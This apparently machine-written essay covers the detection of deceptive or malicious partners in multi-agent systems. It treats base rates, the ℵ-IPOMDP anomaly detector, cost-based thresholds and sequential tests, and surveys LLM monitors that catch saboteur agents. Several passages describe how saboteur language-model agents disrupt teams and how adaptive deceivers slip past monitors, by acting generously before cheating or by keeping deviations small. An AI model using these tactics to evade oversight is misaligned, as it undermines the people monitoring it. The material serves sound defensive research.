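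Suppose the partner who passes you $2 says there was only $4 to share. You know that pots of $4 and $10 are equally common, and you think 30 per cent of partners with $10 would lie. Out of 200 partners, 100 have $4 and say so, and 30 of those with $10 say the same, so the probability that this partner is lying is 30 in 130, or 23 per cent. If you could inspect the pot, and only 5 per cent of partners with $10 would risk a lie, the probability would be 5 in 105, or about 5 per cent. A partner who said there was $10 would give you little reason to suspect a lie, because overstating the pot only makes the partner look mean.

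This incentive check harms honest partners whose true statements happen to benefit them. The 100 partners who really had $4 attract as much suspicion as the 30 liars, and insisting that they are telling the truth will not help them. A check that treated a motive as proof would accuse all 130 and be wrong about 100 of them. An incentive check that counts only money will also miss a partner who lies just to upset you.

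Alon and colleagues define deception by four conditions, one of which is incentive. A deceptive strategy must benefit the deceiver at least as much as any other strategy, and it must lead the victim to consider a false type at least as probable as the true one. The victim must act on the false belief in a way that harms it and benefits the deceiver. The deceiver must also reason more deeply than the victim, so that the victim cannot detect the deception.

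None of these conditions requires a wish to harm, and much ordinary bargaining meets all of them. Alon and colleagues accept that a receiver who refuses offers so that the sender will raise them is deceiving the sender. An agent that treated all such deception as hostile would see every firm negotiator as an enemy.

### Testing whether any model fits

Goal inference ranks the types on a list against each other, so one always ranks highest. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) warns that an observer can settle on a single type even when its partner is not of that type. The DoM(0) receiver made this mistake when it took a DoM(1) sender for a random one. Anomaly detection tests each type on its own, so it can reject all of them.

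Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, designed a general test of an observer's hypothesis about its partner's behaviour. The hypothesis gives a probability for each action the partner might take at each step. The observer uses it to simulate sequences of actions, then scores the real and simulated sequences by how well they fit the hypothesis. One score, for example, divides the probability of each action taken by the probability of the most likely action at that step, and averages these ratios. If the real sequence scores very differently from the simulated ones, the observer rejects the hypothesis.

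Albrecht and Ramamoorthy rejected a hypothesis when its p-value fell below 0.01. A p-value is normally the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis is true, but they approximated it by dividing the height of a fitted curve at the observed score by the curve's maximum height. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a single check rejects a true hypothesis only about 0.24 per cent of the time, rather than the 1 per cent that the threshold suggests.

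They tried the test on 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, and the observer's hypothesis was correct in half of them. The partners' action probabilities varied from step to step but did not depend on what anyone else did. With most combinations of scores, the observer was right nearly 100 per cent of the time. The main exception was a score based only on how often each action occurred overall, which could hardly detect a wrong hypothesis when used alone because the frequencies evened out over time.

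The test was less accurate with partners that reacted to the observer. It still usually accepted correct hypotheses, but it failed to reject many wrong ones. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy explain that the observer only watches, so it can't detect a wrong hypothesis if its own actions never provoke the behaviour that would expose it. Accuracy improved significantly when the observer acted at random and so saw more of what its partner could do.

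If an observer keeps rejecting its hypothesis, they suggest that it form a new one or switch to a default plan such as maximin, which means choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The observer can do either without deciding that its partner is hostile.

### How the ℵ-IPOMDP works

Alon and colleagues used anomaly detection to defend against deceivers that reason more deeply than their victims. They named the system after the Hebrew letter aleph (ℵ), their symbol for the types that an agent cannot model. They compare such a deceiver to a parasite that enters an ant colony by looking like an ant. The guards cannot see through the disguise, but they can notice that the parasite eats instead of working.

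The main simulations again use the 12-round ultimatum game. The DoM(0) receiver updates its beliefs about the random sender and the two threshold senders as usual, but in every round it also applies two tests to each of these types.

The typicality test checks whether the pattern of offers resembles what a given type of sender would produce. For each type, the receiver simulates 200 possible histories, adding one offer to each in every round. It compresses the simulated histories and the real one with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress more than varied ones. The real history passes if its compression ratio lies between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated ratios, where the designer chooses δ.

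Compression detects repetition, which the receiver's Bayesian updating does not count against the random type even when all twelve offers are identical. Only about one random sender in 285 billion would make the same offer twelve times in a row.

Alon and colleagues also describe a simpler version of the typicality test, which compares how often each action occurred with how often it should have occurred. This version works poorly on short histories. In 12 rounds with 11 possible offers, some offer must occur at least twice, which is at least 1.8 times its expected frequency. If the test allowed a deviation of only 10 per cent, every random sender would fail. Alon and colleagues therefore let the tolerance vary with the length of the history.

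The cumulative-reward test checks whether the receiver has earned roughly what it should have. The receiver simulates its total earnings with each type of sender, and a type passes if the real total lies between the ω percentile and the 1 − ω percentile of the simulated totals. The designer chooses ω as well.

This test is hard for a deceiver to avoid because the deceiver gains by leaving the receiver with less than expected. Suppose a sender offers 0.4 in the first round and 0.1 in each later round, and the receiver accepts every offer. After three rounds the receiver has 0.6. More than 90 per cent of random senders would have given the receiver more by then, so with ω = 0.1 the receiver rules out the random type in round 3.

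A type stays on the receiver's list only if it passes both tests in every round. The receiver never restores an excluded type, however well it fits later offers. Alon and colleagues justify this by assuming that agents cannot change type during an interaction. This is a strong assumption, since a partner who misunderstood the rules for two rounds and then played normally could remain excluded for the rest of the game.

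When no types are left, the receiver abandons its model and switches to a punishing policy. In the ultimatum game, it refuses every later offer, which leaves both players with nothing. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the agent plays minimax instead, which protects it against the worst its opponent could do.

The punishment is meant as a deterrent. A DoM(1) sender can work out in advance which offers would end the game by simulating the receiver. With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the deceptive senders in the simulations varied their offers and kept the receiver's total closer to what a random sender would have given it. The sender's earnings relative to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent. However, the senders still imitated a random sender and gave up more of their earnings to do so.

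### What strict settings cost

Alon and colleagues ran the game with five values of δ and five of ω to see how these settings affect honest and deceptive senders. They report 50 random seeds for each of the 25 combinations, although a figure caption gives 20 simulations.

Strict settings greatly reduced the value of the interaction when the sender was random. A receiver that accepted everything from a random sender would earn an average of 0.5 a round. With the loosest settings it earned about 0.4, and with strict ones it flagged so many random senders that the interaction was left nearly worthless. The probability of a false alarm over the game was just under 0.5 when δ and ω were both 0.1, and rose to almost 1 at high values. Alon and colleagues themselves call the mechanism "overly aggressive".

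The width of the band that the reward test accepts explains much of this. With ω at 0.3, the band runs from the 30th to the 70th percentile and contains only about 40 per cent of the totals that the expected type would produce. A sender of exactly that type therefore fails a single check about 60 per cent of the time. Ties lower this figure somewhat, because totals on the edge of the band pass. In the first round, a random sender passes with any offer from 0.3 to 0.7 and fails with the other six of the eleven possible offers, which is 55 per cent of the time. With ω at 0.1, a sender of the expected type fails a single check about 20 per cent of the time, again ignoring ties.

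One passage in the paper describes a small ω as narrowing the band, but in the published algorithm a small ω widens it. The false-alarm results are consistent with the algorithm.

The receiver punishes a sender only after ruling out the random type and both threshold types. A random sender's offers seldom look like a threshold sender's for long, so the receiver usually rules out the threshold types soon. It repeats its checks every round and never readmits a type, so an innocent sender has many chances to fail and no way to recover. Most false alarms come from the typicality test early in the game and from the reward test later.

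Half the failures in the reward test occur because the sender has been too generous. Alon and colleagues note that a designer could make the test respond only to low totals. With ω at 0.3, this would halve the failure rate to about 30 per cent, still far above the 0.24 per cent implied by Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's threshold. Using their threshold would miss more deceivers, especially in a game of 12 rounds.

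The mechanism's benefits against deceivers depended on the sender. Without it, the receiver got about 0.1 a round, which Alon and colleagues call the sucker payoff. The sender that insisted on keeping only 0.1 had room to offer more, and low values of δ and ω roughly doubled the receiver's reward. The sender that insisted on keeping 0.5 had less room to improve its offers and soon triggered the punishment. The receiver then earned less than the sucker payoff unless δ and ω were both 0.1, although the sender also lost heavily.

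These results give a rough estimate of when the mechanism is worth having. At low settings, the receiver loses about 0.1 a round with a random sender and gains about 0.1 a round with the more flexible deceiver. If it met only those two, it would gain overall only if it met the deceiver more often.

Designers cannot easily find the right balance by testing in advance. They can simulate the types on the receiver's list and adjust δ until few of them fail. But the deceiver is, by definition, not on the list, so they cannot use the same method to measure how many deceivers the setting would miss.

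### Why an anomaly is not evidence of hostility

An alarm from the ℵ-IPOMDP means that the partner's behaviour is improbable for every type on its list. Concluding that the partner is probably hostile also requires the probability that a hostile partner would behave that way, which the ℵ-IPOMDP never calculates. If a hostile partner is just as unlikely to behave that way, the alarm is not evidence of hostility.

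Alon and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch could come from the receiver having the wrong prior or the wrong idea of what senders want, but in their simulations they assume that it can only come from a partner at a depth the receiver does not model. Even such a partner need not be hostile, because it might use its greater depth to share more than the receiver expects.

The paper's discussion gives several innocent ways a partner can set off the alarm. The partner may make an odd choice by accident, which happens more often at a high softmax temperature. It may also reason less deeply than the strict hierarchy allows for, as a DoM(-1) partner would facing a DoM(2) agent.

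In the zero-sum simulations, a row player and a column player choose moves in a game with two possible payoff tables, and only the row player may know which table applies. A DoM(1) row player uses this knowledge to mislead its opponent about the table. A DoM(2) column player recognises the bluff and exploits it. A row player with the ℵ-mechanism detects that its opponent is not behaving like the DoM(0) player it expected, and switches to minimax. Both players then end up with nothing.

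Alon and colleagues present this as protection from a more sophisticated opponent, and the outcome is more equal. But the row player started the deception, and the behaviour it flagged was its opponent's defence. The row player could infer from the anomaly that its model was wrong, but not who was exploiting whom.

Alon and colleagues suggest that an oversensitive detector of this kind offers an alternative explanation of paranoia that does not require over-mentalizing. It could explain why someone feels that something is wrong about another person but cannot say what. By Raihani and Bell's definition, though, a paranoid person also believes that others intend harm. The ℵ-IPOMDP holds no belief about its partner's intent, so its false alarms resemble paranoia mainly in the hostile action that follows them. To be paranoid by this definition, a person would also have to attribute the anomaly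 to malice.

A designer can stop an artificial agent from taking that step automatically. Alon and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no result with a measure of how well the behaviour fits each type, so that the agent responds differently to a slightly odd partner than to a wildly improbable one. After an alarm, the agent could also add new types to its list, including benign ones, and compare them using goal inference. Or it could test its partner, as Alon and colleagues say security systems need to do when verifying a user's identity. In the ultimatum game, refusing one offer would help distinguish a threshold sender from a random one, because only the threshold sender would raise its offer in response.

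### Language models as judges of intent

A language-model classifier reads what agents have written or done and returns a label or a score, so the designer does not have to list types or write down payoffs. This suits open-ended work, where nobody could specify every innocent way to behave. But when the classifier gets something wrong, the designer has no explicit prior or likelihood to inspect.

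*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tests a monitor that reads messages between agents, using 500 synthetic attacks and 500 synthetic benign messages. Gemma 4 12B, a language model run locally, caught 83.8 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 11.4 per cent of the benign messages. Of the 476 messages it flagged, 57 were benign, or about 12 per cent. This share is so low partly because half the test messages were attacks, which would be unusual in practice.

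The Sentinel monitor added a set of fixed rules and a behavioural check to a language model, Gemma. When any one of the three could raise an alarm by itself, false alarms rose to 16.8 per cent and overall performance did not improve. The ℵ-IPOMDP combines its tests in the same way, ruling out a type that fails either one. Sentinel did as well as Gemma alone when only the most precise rules could raise an alarm that the language model had not also raised.

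A second model, Qwen3 8B, initially flagged too few messages. After the researchers adjusted its thresholds using separate data, its F1 score rose from 0.562 to 0.798. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. The model had not become better at telling attacks from ordinary messages, so its low initial score was largely due to its threshold settings.

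The behavioural check caught some multi-message attacks that the rules had missed. But it could not distinguish an attacker probing for weaknesses from someone with a legitimate reason to try again, such as a user rewording a request that had failed.

Other systems examine actions. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) checks an agent's actions in up to three layers, and a language model judges only those that the earlier layers leave undecided. The system's false-positive rate is the percentage of benign action logs that it fails to allow. This rate is not directly comparable to Sentinel's, which is a percentage of single messages, because a log can contain many actions and each one is another chance to block innocent work.

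Detecting a malicious member of a group is harder, because a saboteur can do damage while appearing helpful. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) placed one malicious agent in teams of language-model agents and gave it one of four strategies: arguing for a plausible but inferior answer, shifting the discussion to a different problem, presenting false information as accepted fact, or slowing everyone down with needless detail.

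Xie and colleagues' detector, AgentXposed, monitors the agents' behaviour and gives them questionnaires that become more probing as suspicion grows. The questions draw on HEXACO, a six-trait model of personality, and on the Reid technique, an interrogation method. They tested the detector on logs of teams answering multiple-choice questions. Across the four strategies and three ways of organising the team, the HEXACO version caught between 56 and 78 per cent of the malicious agents. Between 16 and 25 per cent of the agents it flagged were innocent.

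This last figure differs from the false-alarm rate, which is the share of all innocent agents that the detector flagged. The published percentages are consistent with 80 malicious agents in each condition and 12 to 16 innocent ones flagged alongside them. If the teams contained 160 innocent agents in total, 16 false alarms would be a rate of 10 per cent, and if they contained 400, the rate would be 4 per cent.

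The delaying strategy was the hardest to detect, which Xie and colleagues attribute to how closely its language resembles that of benign agents. An agent that keeps raising minor concerns and asking for further checks may be sabotaging the team or being conscientious. Similarly, an agent sabotaging the team by defending an inferior answer uses arguments that a cautious colleague would make. For much cruder attacks, such as confidently stating invented facts, detection F1 scores were above 0.89 when a central coordinator ran the team. A detector that does well on blatant attacks may therefore still be poor at distinguishing a subtle saboteur from a careful teammate.

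In these experiments, an agent counts as malicious because the researchers gave it hidden instructions to disrupt the team. Other studies use the word more loosely. In some of the tests in *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), the "malicious" agents have false information planted in their memories, and in others they pass on misleading results from their tools. The paper presents a detector that uses activations, the internal signals of a language model. It compares this detector with G-Safeguard, which learns from labelled examples of malicious interactions, and BlindGuard, which learns to spot anomalies without labels. The paper's measures include the false-positive rate.

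An agent that sets off an alarm may have no hostile goal and may just be repeating what it believes is true. Isolating it can still be sensible, because its errors could spread to the rest of the group. But if an attacker corrupted its memory or tools, someone who treats the alarm as proof of bad intent will investigate the agent instead of the attacker.

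## Choosing how much evidence is enough

A designer has to decide how strong the evidence must be before an agent isolates a suspect or takes any other precaution against it. Alon and colleagues made this choice when they set δ and ω for the ℵ-IPOMDP, which punished nearly every random sender under strict settings. To choose well, the designer needs to know how good the evidence is, how common hostile partners are, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

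Suppose an agent will meet 10,000 partners, 1 per cent of them hostile. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the hostile partners and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

| | Hostile | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged partners are hostile, or 16 per cent. A flag makes a partner 16 times as likely to be hostile as before, but there are so many benign partners that a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes the same problem in software that watches for computer break-ins, and concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in its performance. In the example, catching all 100 hostile partners would raise the hostile share of those flagged only to 17 per cent, while wrongly flagging 1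 per cent of benign partners instead of 5 per cent would raise it to 49 per cent.

### Moving the criterion or improving the evidence

In signal detection theory, an observer gives each case a score for how strong the evidence is, and reports a signal when the score passes a cut-off called the criterion. Hostile partners score higher on average than benign ones, but the two groups overlap, so any criterion produces some mistakes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when language models choose to act, gives the standard formulas:

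d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the hit rate and FA is the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.05) is −1.64. Sensitivity, d′, measures how far apart the two groups' scores are. The criterion, c, is zero when the cut-off lies halfway between the groups, and positive when the observer is more reluctant to report a signal. The formulas assume both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. The detector in the example has a d′ of 3.29 and a c of 0.

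The table shows what happens to the 10,000 partners if the designer moves the criterion, and if the designer finds better evidence instead.

| Detector | d′ | c | Hostile partners missed | Benign partners flagged | Hostile share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower to flag | 3.29 | 0.68 | 17 | 99 | 46% |
| Original | 3.29 | 0 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| Quicker to flag | 3.29 | −0.80 | 1 | 1,980 | 5% |
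| Better evidence | 4 | 0 | 2 | 225 | 30% |

Moving the criterion trades one kind of error for the other, and only the last detector improves on the original in both respects.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. Changing the criterion moves the detector along its curve, while better evidence moves the whole curve towards the upper-left corner, where there are many hits and few false alarms. A detector that guesses lies on the diagonal. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) plots detectors of gradual drift this way for several simulated robots. For two of the robots, most detectors cluster in the upper-left corner. For a third, Walker2d, they lie along the diagonal, so a designer who adjusted the settings to catch more drift would also get more false alarms, in about the same proportion.

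A change in the criterion can easily be mistaken for a change in ability. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports that steering a model that reads images and text towards fear while it assesses damaged buildings shifts its criterion. The paper points out that if a test set contains many buildings in the category the model is looking for, reporting that category more readily can raise accuracy even if the model is no better at telling the buildings apart. The same could happen to a malice detector tested on a set where half the partners are hostile. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) similarly predicts that language models reviewing other systems' work will reject more correct answers when given a longer account of the steps taken, without necessarily becoming worse at spotting flaws.

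### Setting the threshold from the costs

The criterion is a point on the scale of evidence, whereas the decision threshold is a probability of malice. The threshold follows from the rule of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost, which *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states for classification in general.

Let p be the probability that a partner is hostile. If the agent takes precautions, they are wasted when the partner is benign, so their expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm. If the agent trusts the partner, the expected cost is p × C_M, where C_M is the cost of a miss. Precautions are the cheaper option when p × C_M is greater than (1 − p) × C_FA, which rearranges to:

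p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. The flagged partners have a 16 per cent chance of being hostile and the others have a 0.05 per cent chance, so the agent should take precautions against the flagged partners and trust the rest. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, this policy does 495 units of harm through false alarms and 250 through the five misses, or 745 in total. Trusting everyone would do 5,000 units of harm, and taking precautions against everyone would do 9,900.

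The agent should therefore take precautions against all 590 flagged partners, even though it would be wrong 84 per cent of the time if it concluded that a flagged partner was hostile.

The threshold depends on the precaution. If ending the partnership with a benign partner meant a loss of 10 units, the threshold for ending it would be 10/60, or 17 per cent. A flag alone would fall just short of that.

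If the agent can see each partner's score, not just the flag, it can do slightly better. Benign partners outnumber hostile ones by 99 to 1 and a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, so precautions are worthwhile when the evidence is at least 99/50, or 1.98, times as likely from a hostile partner as from a benign one. At the original criterion, the evidence is equally likely from either. Raising c to about 0.21 would miss two or three more hostile partners but avoid flagging about 180 benign ones, and the total harm would fall to the equivalent of about 693 false alarms. Hostile partners are so rare that this detector should lean slightly against flagging, even though a miss does much more harm.

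The formula assumes that correct decisions involve no loss, so precautions against a partner who really is hostile must use no energy or other resources and must work completely. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) drops the assumption that precautions use no resources. In its example, fleeing from a noise that might be a lion burns 100 calories whether or not there is a lion, and a lion attack means a loss of 10,000. Fleeing is worthwhile if the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1 per cent. The general formula gives the same threshold if the loss from a miss is counted as the extra loss from not fleeing, 9,900 calories.

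This correction hardly matters when the harm is much larger than the loss from taking the precaution, but otherwise it can. If a precaution loses the agent 1 unit whether or not the partner is malicious, and prevents a harm of 2 units when the partner is, the threshold is 50 per cent. Putting 1 and 2 straight into the formula gives 33 per cent. If the precaution prevents only half the harm, it is never worth taking.

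### Why many false alarms can be worth having

Nesse uses the lion calculation to explain why people so often cough, vomit or feel anxious when nothing is wrong. Because these defences do little harm, a well-regulated body will produce many false alarms, like a smoke detector that goes off when someone burns the toast. The share of false alarms in the lion example should be lower than the 99 per cent he gives, because that figure holds only if every noise that prompts a response is exactly at the 1 per cent threshold, and some noises are much more likely to come from a lion. Nesse adds that better information can reduce false alarms without making anyone less safe.

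*Biases in social judgment* (Haselton and Buss, 2003) applies similar reasoning to human thought. Its error management theory holds that some biases are not flaws, because they lead people to make the less harmful mistake. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) gives the theory a mathematical form based on signal detection. In its example, sticks outnumber snakes nine to one, and ignoring a snake does an animal 50 times as much harm as avoiding a stick. The animal should treat an object as a snake even if a stick is five times as likely as a snake to produce what it sees.

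Haselton and Nettle say that, given the evidence, the object in this case is over five times more likely to be a stick than a snake, but that leaves out the base rate. Sticks were already nine times as common as snakes, so the object is about 50 times as likely to be a stick. The chance of a snake is therefore about 2 per cent, as the threshold formula requires.

They extend the theory to suspicion of other people. Over human history, they argue, failing to notice an aggressor usually did more harm than fearing someone harmless, especially among strangers from rival groups. Within a group, unfounded accusations did more harm because they led to damaging conflict between allies. They expect people to be most suspicious where they are insecure, and cite Roderick Kramer's finding that first-year business students were more likely than second-years to take an unreturned phone call personally.

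Kramer's result is consistent with error management, but it doesn't show that the first-years were biased. Newcomers may really have their calls ignored more often. They may also know less about their classmates, which would make a range of explanations reasonable.

The smoke-detector principle also applies less readily to suspicion than to coughing. It requires the response to do little harm, and Haselton and Nettle themselves say that wrongly assuming that others think badly of you could do significant damage to your social network. The harm from a false alarm includes whatever the innocent person does in return. If this made a false alarm half as harmful as a miss, the threshold would be 33 per cent, and a flag alone would not justify the agent in the example taking precautions against a partner.

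### Caution does not require a biased belief

McKay and Efferson accept that people should lean towards the less harmful mistake, but argue that this is a bias in behaviour, which ordinary expected-utility theory already explains. They trace the confusion of behaviour with belief to *The Paranoid Optimist*, which defines adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, the agent in the running example believes that all 590 flagged partners are hostile, even though it gives each a 16 per cent chance of being hostile.

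One example is a man in a bar who will approach a woman if he thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance that she is interested. If 2 per cent of women are, and he knows this, he will approach every woman he meets and 98 per cent will turn him down. He will look overconfident even though his beliefs about his chances are accurate.

McKay and Efferson argue that error management can also explain biased beliefs only if it assumes that something prevented people from evolving accurate ones. They discuss the finding that people expect an approaching sound to arrive sooner than it does. Being ready too early is better than being ready too late, but it would be better still to estimate the arrival time correctly and then prepare early. A biased estimate helps only if accurate estimates are unavailable, for instance because the brain circuitry they require would use too many resources. Johnson et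 al. (2013) respond by defending the view that people needed to evolve biases to behave adaptively.

Experiments cannot easily settle the question. McKay and Efferson examine a study by Wilke and Barrett that paid participants the same for every correct guess, so both kinds of mistake cost the same. The participants guessed as if hits came in streaks, although the sequences were as random as coin tosses. Their guesses may not reflect a biased belief, because every guessing strategy earned the same on average, and even participants who knew the sequence was random had no reason to guess differently.

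The builder of an artificial agent with explicit probabilities can usually avoid the problem by lowering the threshold and leaving the belief alone. This matters when several decisions draw on one belief. Suppose the builder instead inflates the agent's estimate for flagged partners from 16 to 60 per cent to ensure that it takes precautions. The precautions will be the same, but another program that reads the estimate and expels anyone above 50 per cent will expel 495 benign partners.

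### How repeated checks add up

So far, the agent has checked each partner once. If it checks a benign partner 100 times, with an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 63 per cent chance of flagging that partner at least once (1 − 0.99^100). It would therefore flag about 6,300 of the 9,900 benign partners in the example. At the detector's original false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it would flag more than 99 per cent of them.

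*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows that looking for many different signs has a similar effect. Its hypothetical system records 1,000 facts about each person, such as visits to particular places, and flags anyone with at least 15 suspicious ones. Each fact has a 0.5 per cent chance of looking suspicious by coincidence. It would be practically impossible for an innocent person to match 15 facts chosen in advance, but any 15 of the 1,000 will do, so the system flags about 226 people in a city of a million innocents. Raising the requirement to 20 would bring the expected number of innocent people flagged below one, but the system would then miss any real target with 15 to 19 suspicious facts.

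Both calculations assume that results are independent. If people's results tend to rise and fall together but each person's own chance of a false alert stays the same, the alerts cluster, so at least one false alert becomes less likely than Pollanen's formula gives. Pollanen writes that it becomes more likely. False alarms can also cluster when one partner is checked repeatedly. If an odd but harmless habit causes every false alarm, 1 per cent of benign partners might fail all 100 checks while the rest pass every time. The total number of false alarms would be the same as with independent checks, but spread over fewer partners.

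A designer could compensate by requiring much stronger evidence at each check. With 100 checks, a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent per check would keep the total risk at about 1 per cent. But the designer would have to know the number of checks in advance, and this method discards useful evidence, because a partner who nearly fails every check gets the same clean record as one who never comes close.

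### Testing as the evidence arrives

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, provides a remedy that combines the evidence from every round. The observer keeps a running likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the behaviour so far is from a hostile partner than from a benign one. It flags the partner if the ratio reaches an upper boundary, clears the partner if it falls to a lower one, and otherwise keeps watching. If α is the false-alarm rate that the designer will accept and β is the acceptable rate of misses, the boundaries are approximately:

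Upper: (1 − β) / α

Lower: β / (1 − α)

With α at 1 per cent and β at 5 per cent, the upper boundary is 95 and the lower is about 0.05. Suppose again that 90 per cent of malicious partners and 40 per cent of benign ones keep most of the money in any round of the money-splitting game. The ratio starts at 1. A selfish split multiplies it by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and a generous split multiplies it by 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. Six selfish splits in a row raise it to about 130, so the observer flags the partner. Two generous splits at the start lower it to about 0.03, so the observer clears the partner.

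In this example, the test flags about 0.75 per cent of benign partners and misses about 2 per cent of hostile ones. Both rates are lower than the designer asked for, because the ratio moves in jumps and usually overshoots the boundary. The test takes an average of about five rounds to decide about a benign partner and eight or nine for a hostile one. If 1 per cent of 10,000 partners were hostile, it would flag about 98 hostile partners and 75 benign ones, so a flagged partner would more likely be hostile than benign. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test between two fully specified alternatives can match the error rates of Wald's test with fewer observations on average.

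The agent can protect itself before it decides whether it faces malice. A single selfish split raises the probability of malice from 1 to 2.2 per cent, which is above the 2 per cent threshold for a minor precaution.

Wald's test has two weaknesses when the partner may be either deceiving the observer or acting out of habit. It treats each round as independent of the others, so it flags a benign partner who always keeps most of the money. A hostile partner can also pass the test by splitting the money generously twice, then cheat once the observer has stopped watching.

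Newer methods solve the second problem by never clearing anyone. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes tests that can run indefinitely and reject a hypothesis whenever the evidence against it reaches 1/α. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) uses a gambling analogy to explain why this is safe. In a series of fair bets, the chance of ever doubling your money is at most 50 per cent, and the chance of ever multiplying it by 100 is at most 1 per cent.

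The running ratio in the example behaves like the winnings from such bets. If the partner is benign, each split has a 40 per cent chance of multiplying the ratio by 2.25 and a 60 per cent chance of dividing it by six, so on average the ratio stays the same. An observer that flags a partner only when the ratio reaches 100 will therefore flag at most 1 per cent of benign partners, however long it watches. But a deceiver can lower the ratio by being generous first. After ten generous splits, it could keep most of the money 27 times in a row without being flagged. The observer could limit this by resetting the ratio from time to time, but each reset gives benign partners another chance, of up to 1 per cent, of being wrongly flagged.

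Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) use this approach in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* to monitor whether players keep to an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. They warn that repeating an ordinary fixed-sample test as the data grow resembles p-hacking, or analysing data in different ways until something looks significant. Their method bets in each round that a player would have earned more from some other action, and raises an alarm if the winnings grow large enough. Since the observer may not know how large a deviation to expect, the method spreads its money over bets of many sizes.

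As with the ℵ-IPOMDP, an alarm alone is not evidence of malice, because a generous or careless player can set it off as well as a spiteful one. A greedy player who already earns as much as possible will not set it off.

### When the costs or the base rate are unknown

A sequential test can control its false-alarm rate without an estimate of how common hostile partners are, but it needs an accurate model of how benign partners behave. *E-valuator* (2025), which applies sequential tests to the step-by-step records of AI agents, notes that the simple 1/α rule works without calibration data if the process measuring the evidence is exactly right. A wrong model can cause many more false alarms than intended. If benign partners keep most of the money 60 per cent of the time but the observer thinks it is 40 per cent, a test designed to flag at most 1 per cent of them will flag about one in five.

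The threshold also depends on the base rate, but a rough estimate is often enough. In the running example, taking precautions against flagged partners and trusting everyone else is the best policy for any base rate between about 0.1 and 28 per cent. At lower base rates, even flagged partners are too unlikely to be hostile for precautions to be worthwhile, and at higher ones, unflagged partners are too risky to trust. If the base rate is 1 per cent but it is unclear how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, the same policy is best as long as a miss is between about 5 and 1,900 times as bad.

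The range can still leave out real cases. If only one partner in 2,000 were hostile, the same detector's flags would hardly be worth acting on. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma for computer networks with few hackers, where responding to every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the system useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times as a solution.

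McKay and Efferson show that the threshold is most sensitive to the ratio of harm between the two errors when they are about equally bad. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 50 per cent, and if it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent. Going from nine to 99 times as bad lowers the threshold by only another nine percentage points, to 1 per cent. So a designer who is unsure whether a miss is twice or ten times as bad has more to gain from finding out than one who is unsure whether it is 50 or 100 times as bad, at least if most partners' probabilities of malice are well above the lowest thresholds.

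When neither the costs nor the probabilities are known, an agent can try to learn both from past cases, as Elkan (2001) proposed in a technical report with B. Zadrozny. This is difficult when the agent suspects malice, because its precautions keep it from gathering the evidence it needs. If it refuses to lend to anyone it has flagged, it never discovers which of them would have repaid. To estimate how many were benign, it would have to lend to a few of them anyway, preferably in small sums.

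### When the partner adapts to the threshold

A hostile partner that knows how the detector works can change its behaviour to avoid being flagged. Suppose hostile partners do this and the hit rate falls from 95 to 40 per cent. The agent still flags 495 benign partners but now misses 60 hostile ones, and its total cost rises from 745 to 3,495. Precautions against everyone would still cost 9,900, and the chance that an unflagged partner is hostile is only 0.6 per cent, so the agent should keep trusting unflagged partners. The agent needs evidence that is harder to fake, unless a different criterion happens to suit the new behaviour.

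Sequential tests offer some protection because a partner that avoids setting off the alarm must limit the damage it does. Gauthier and colleagues give an upper bound on the average time their method takes to detect a deviation. The bound grows roughly with the inverse square of the deviation's size, so a partner that halves its deviation can go undetected for about four times as long and may do more damage in total.

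*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) bounds the damage more directly. Its alarm counts bad events, such as failures, and compares them with a reference rate. For a planned run of 100 episodes and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the bound is about 21 more bad events than the reference rate predicts before the alarm sounds. For 10,000 episodes, it is about 260. The adversary can do more harm in total over the longer run, but only at a rate of about 3 extra events per 100 episodes instead of 21. Whether an agent can tolerate this depends on how much harm a single event does, because a partner that needs only one successful theft can take everything before a test of this kind has enough evidence to raise the alarm.

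## Acting on suspicion without making it worse

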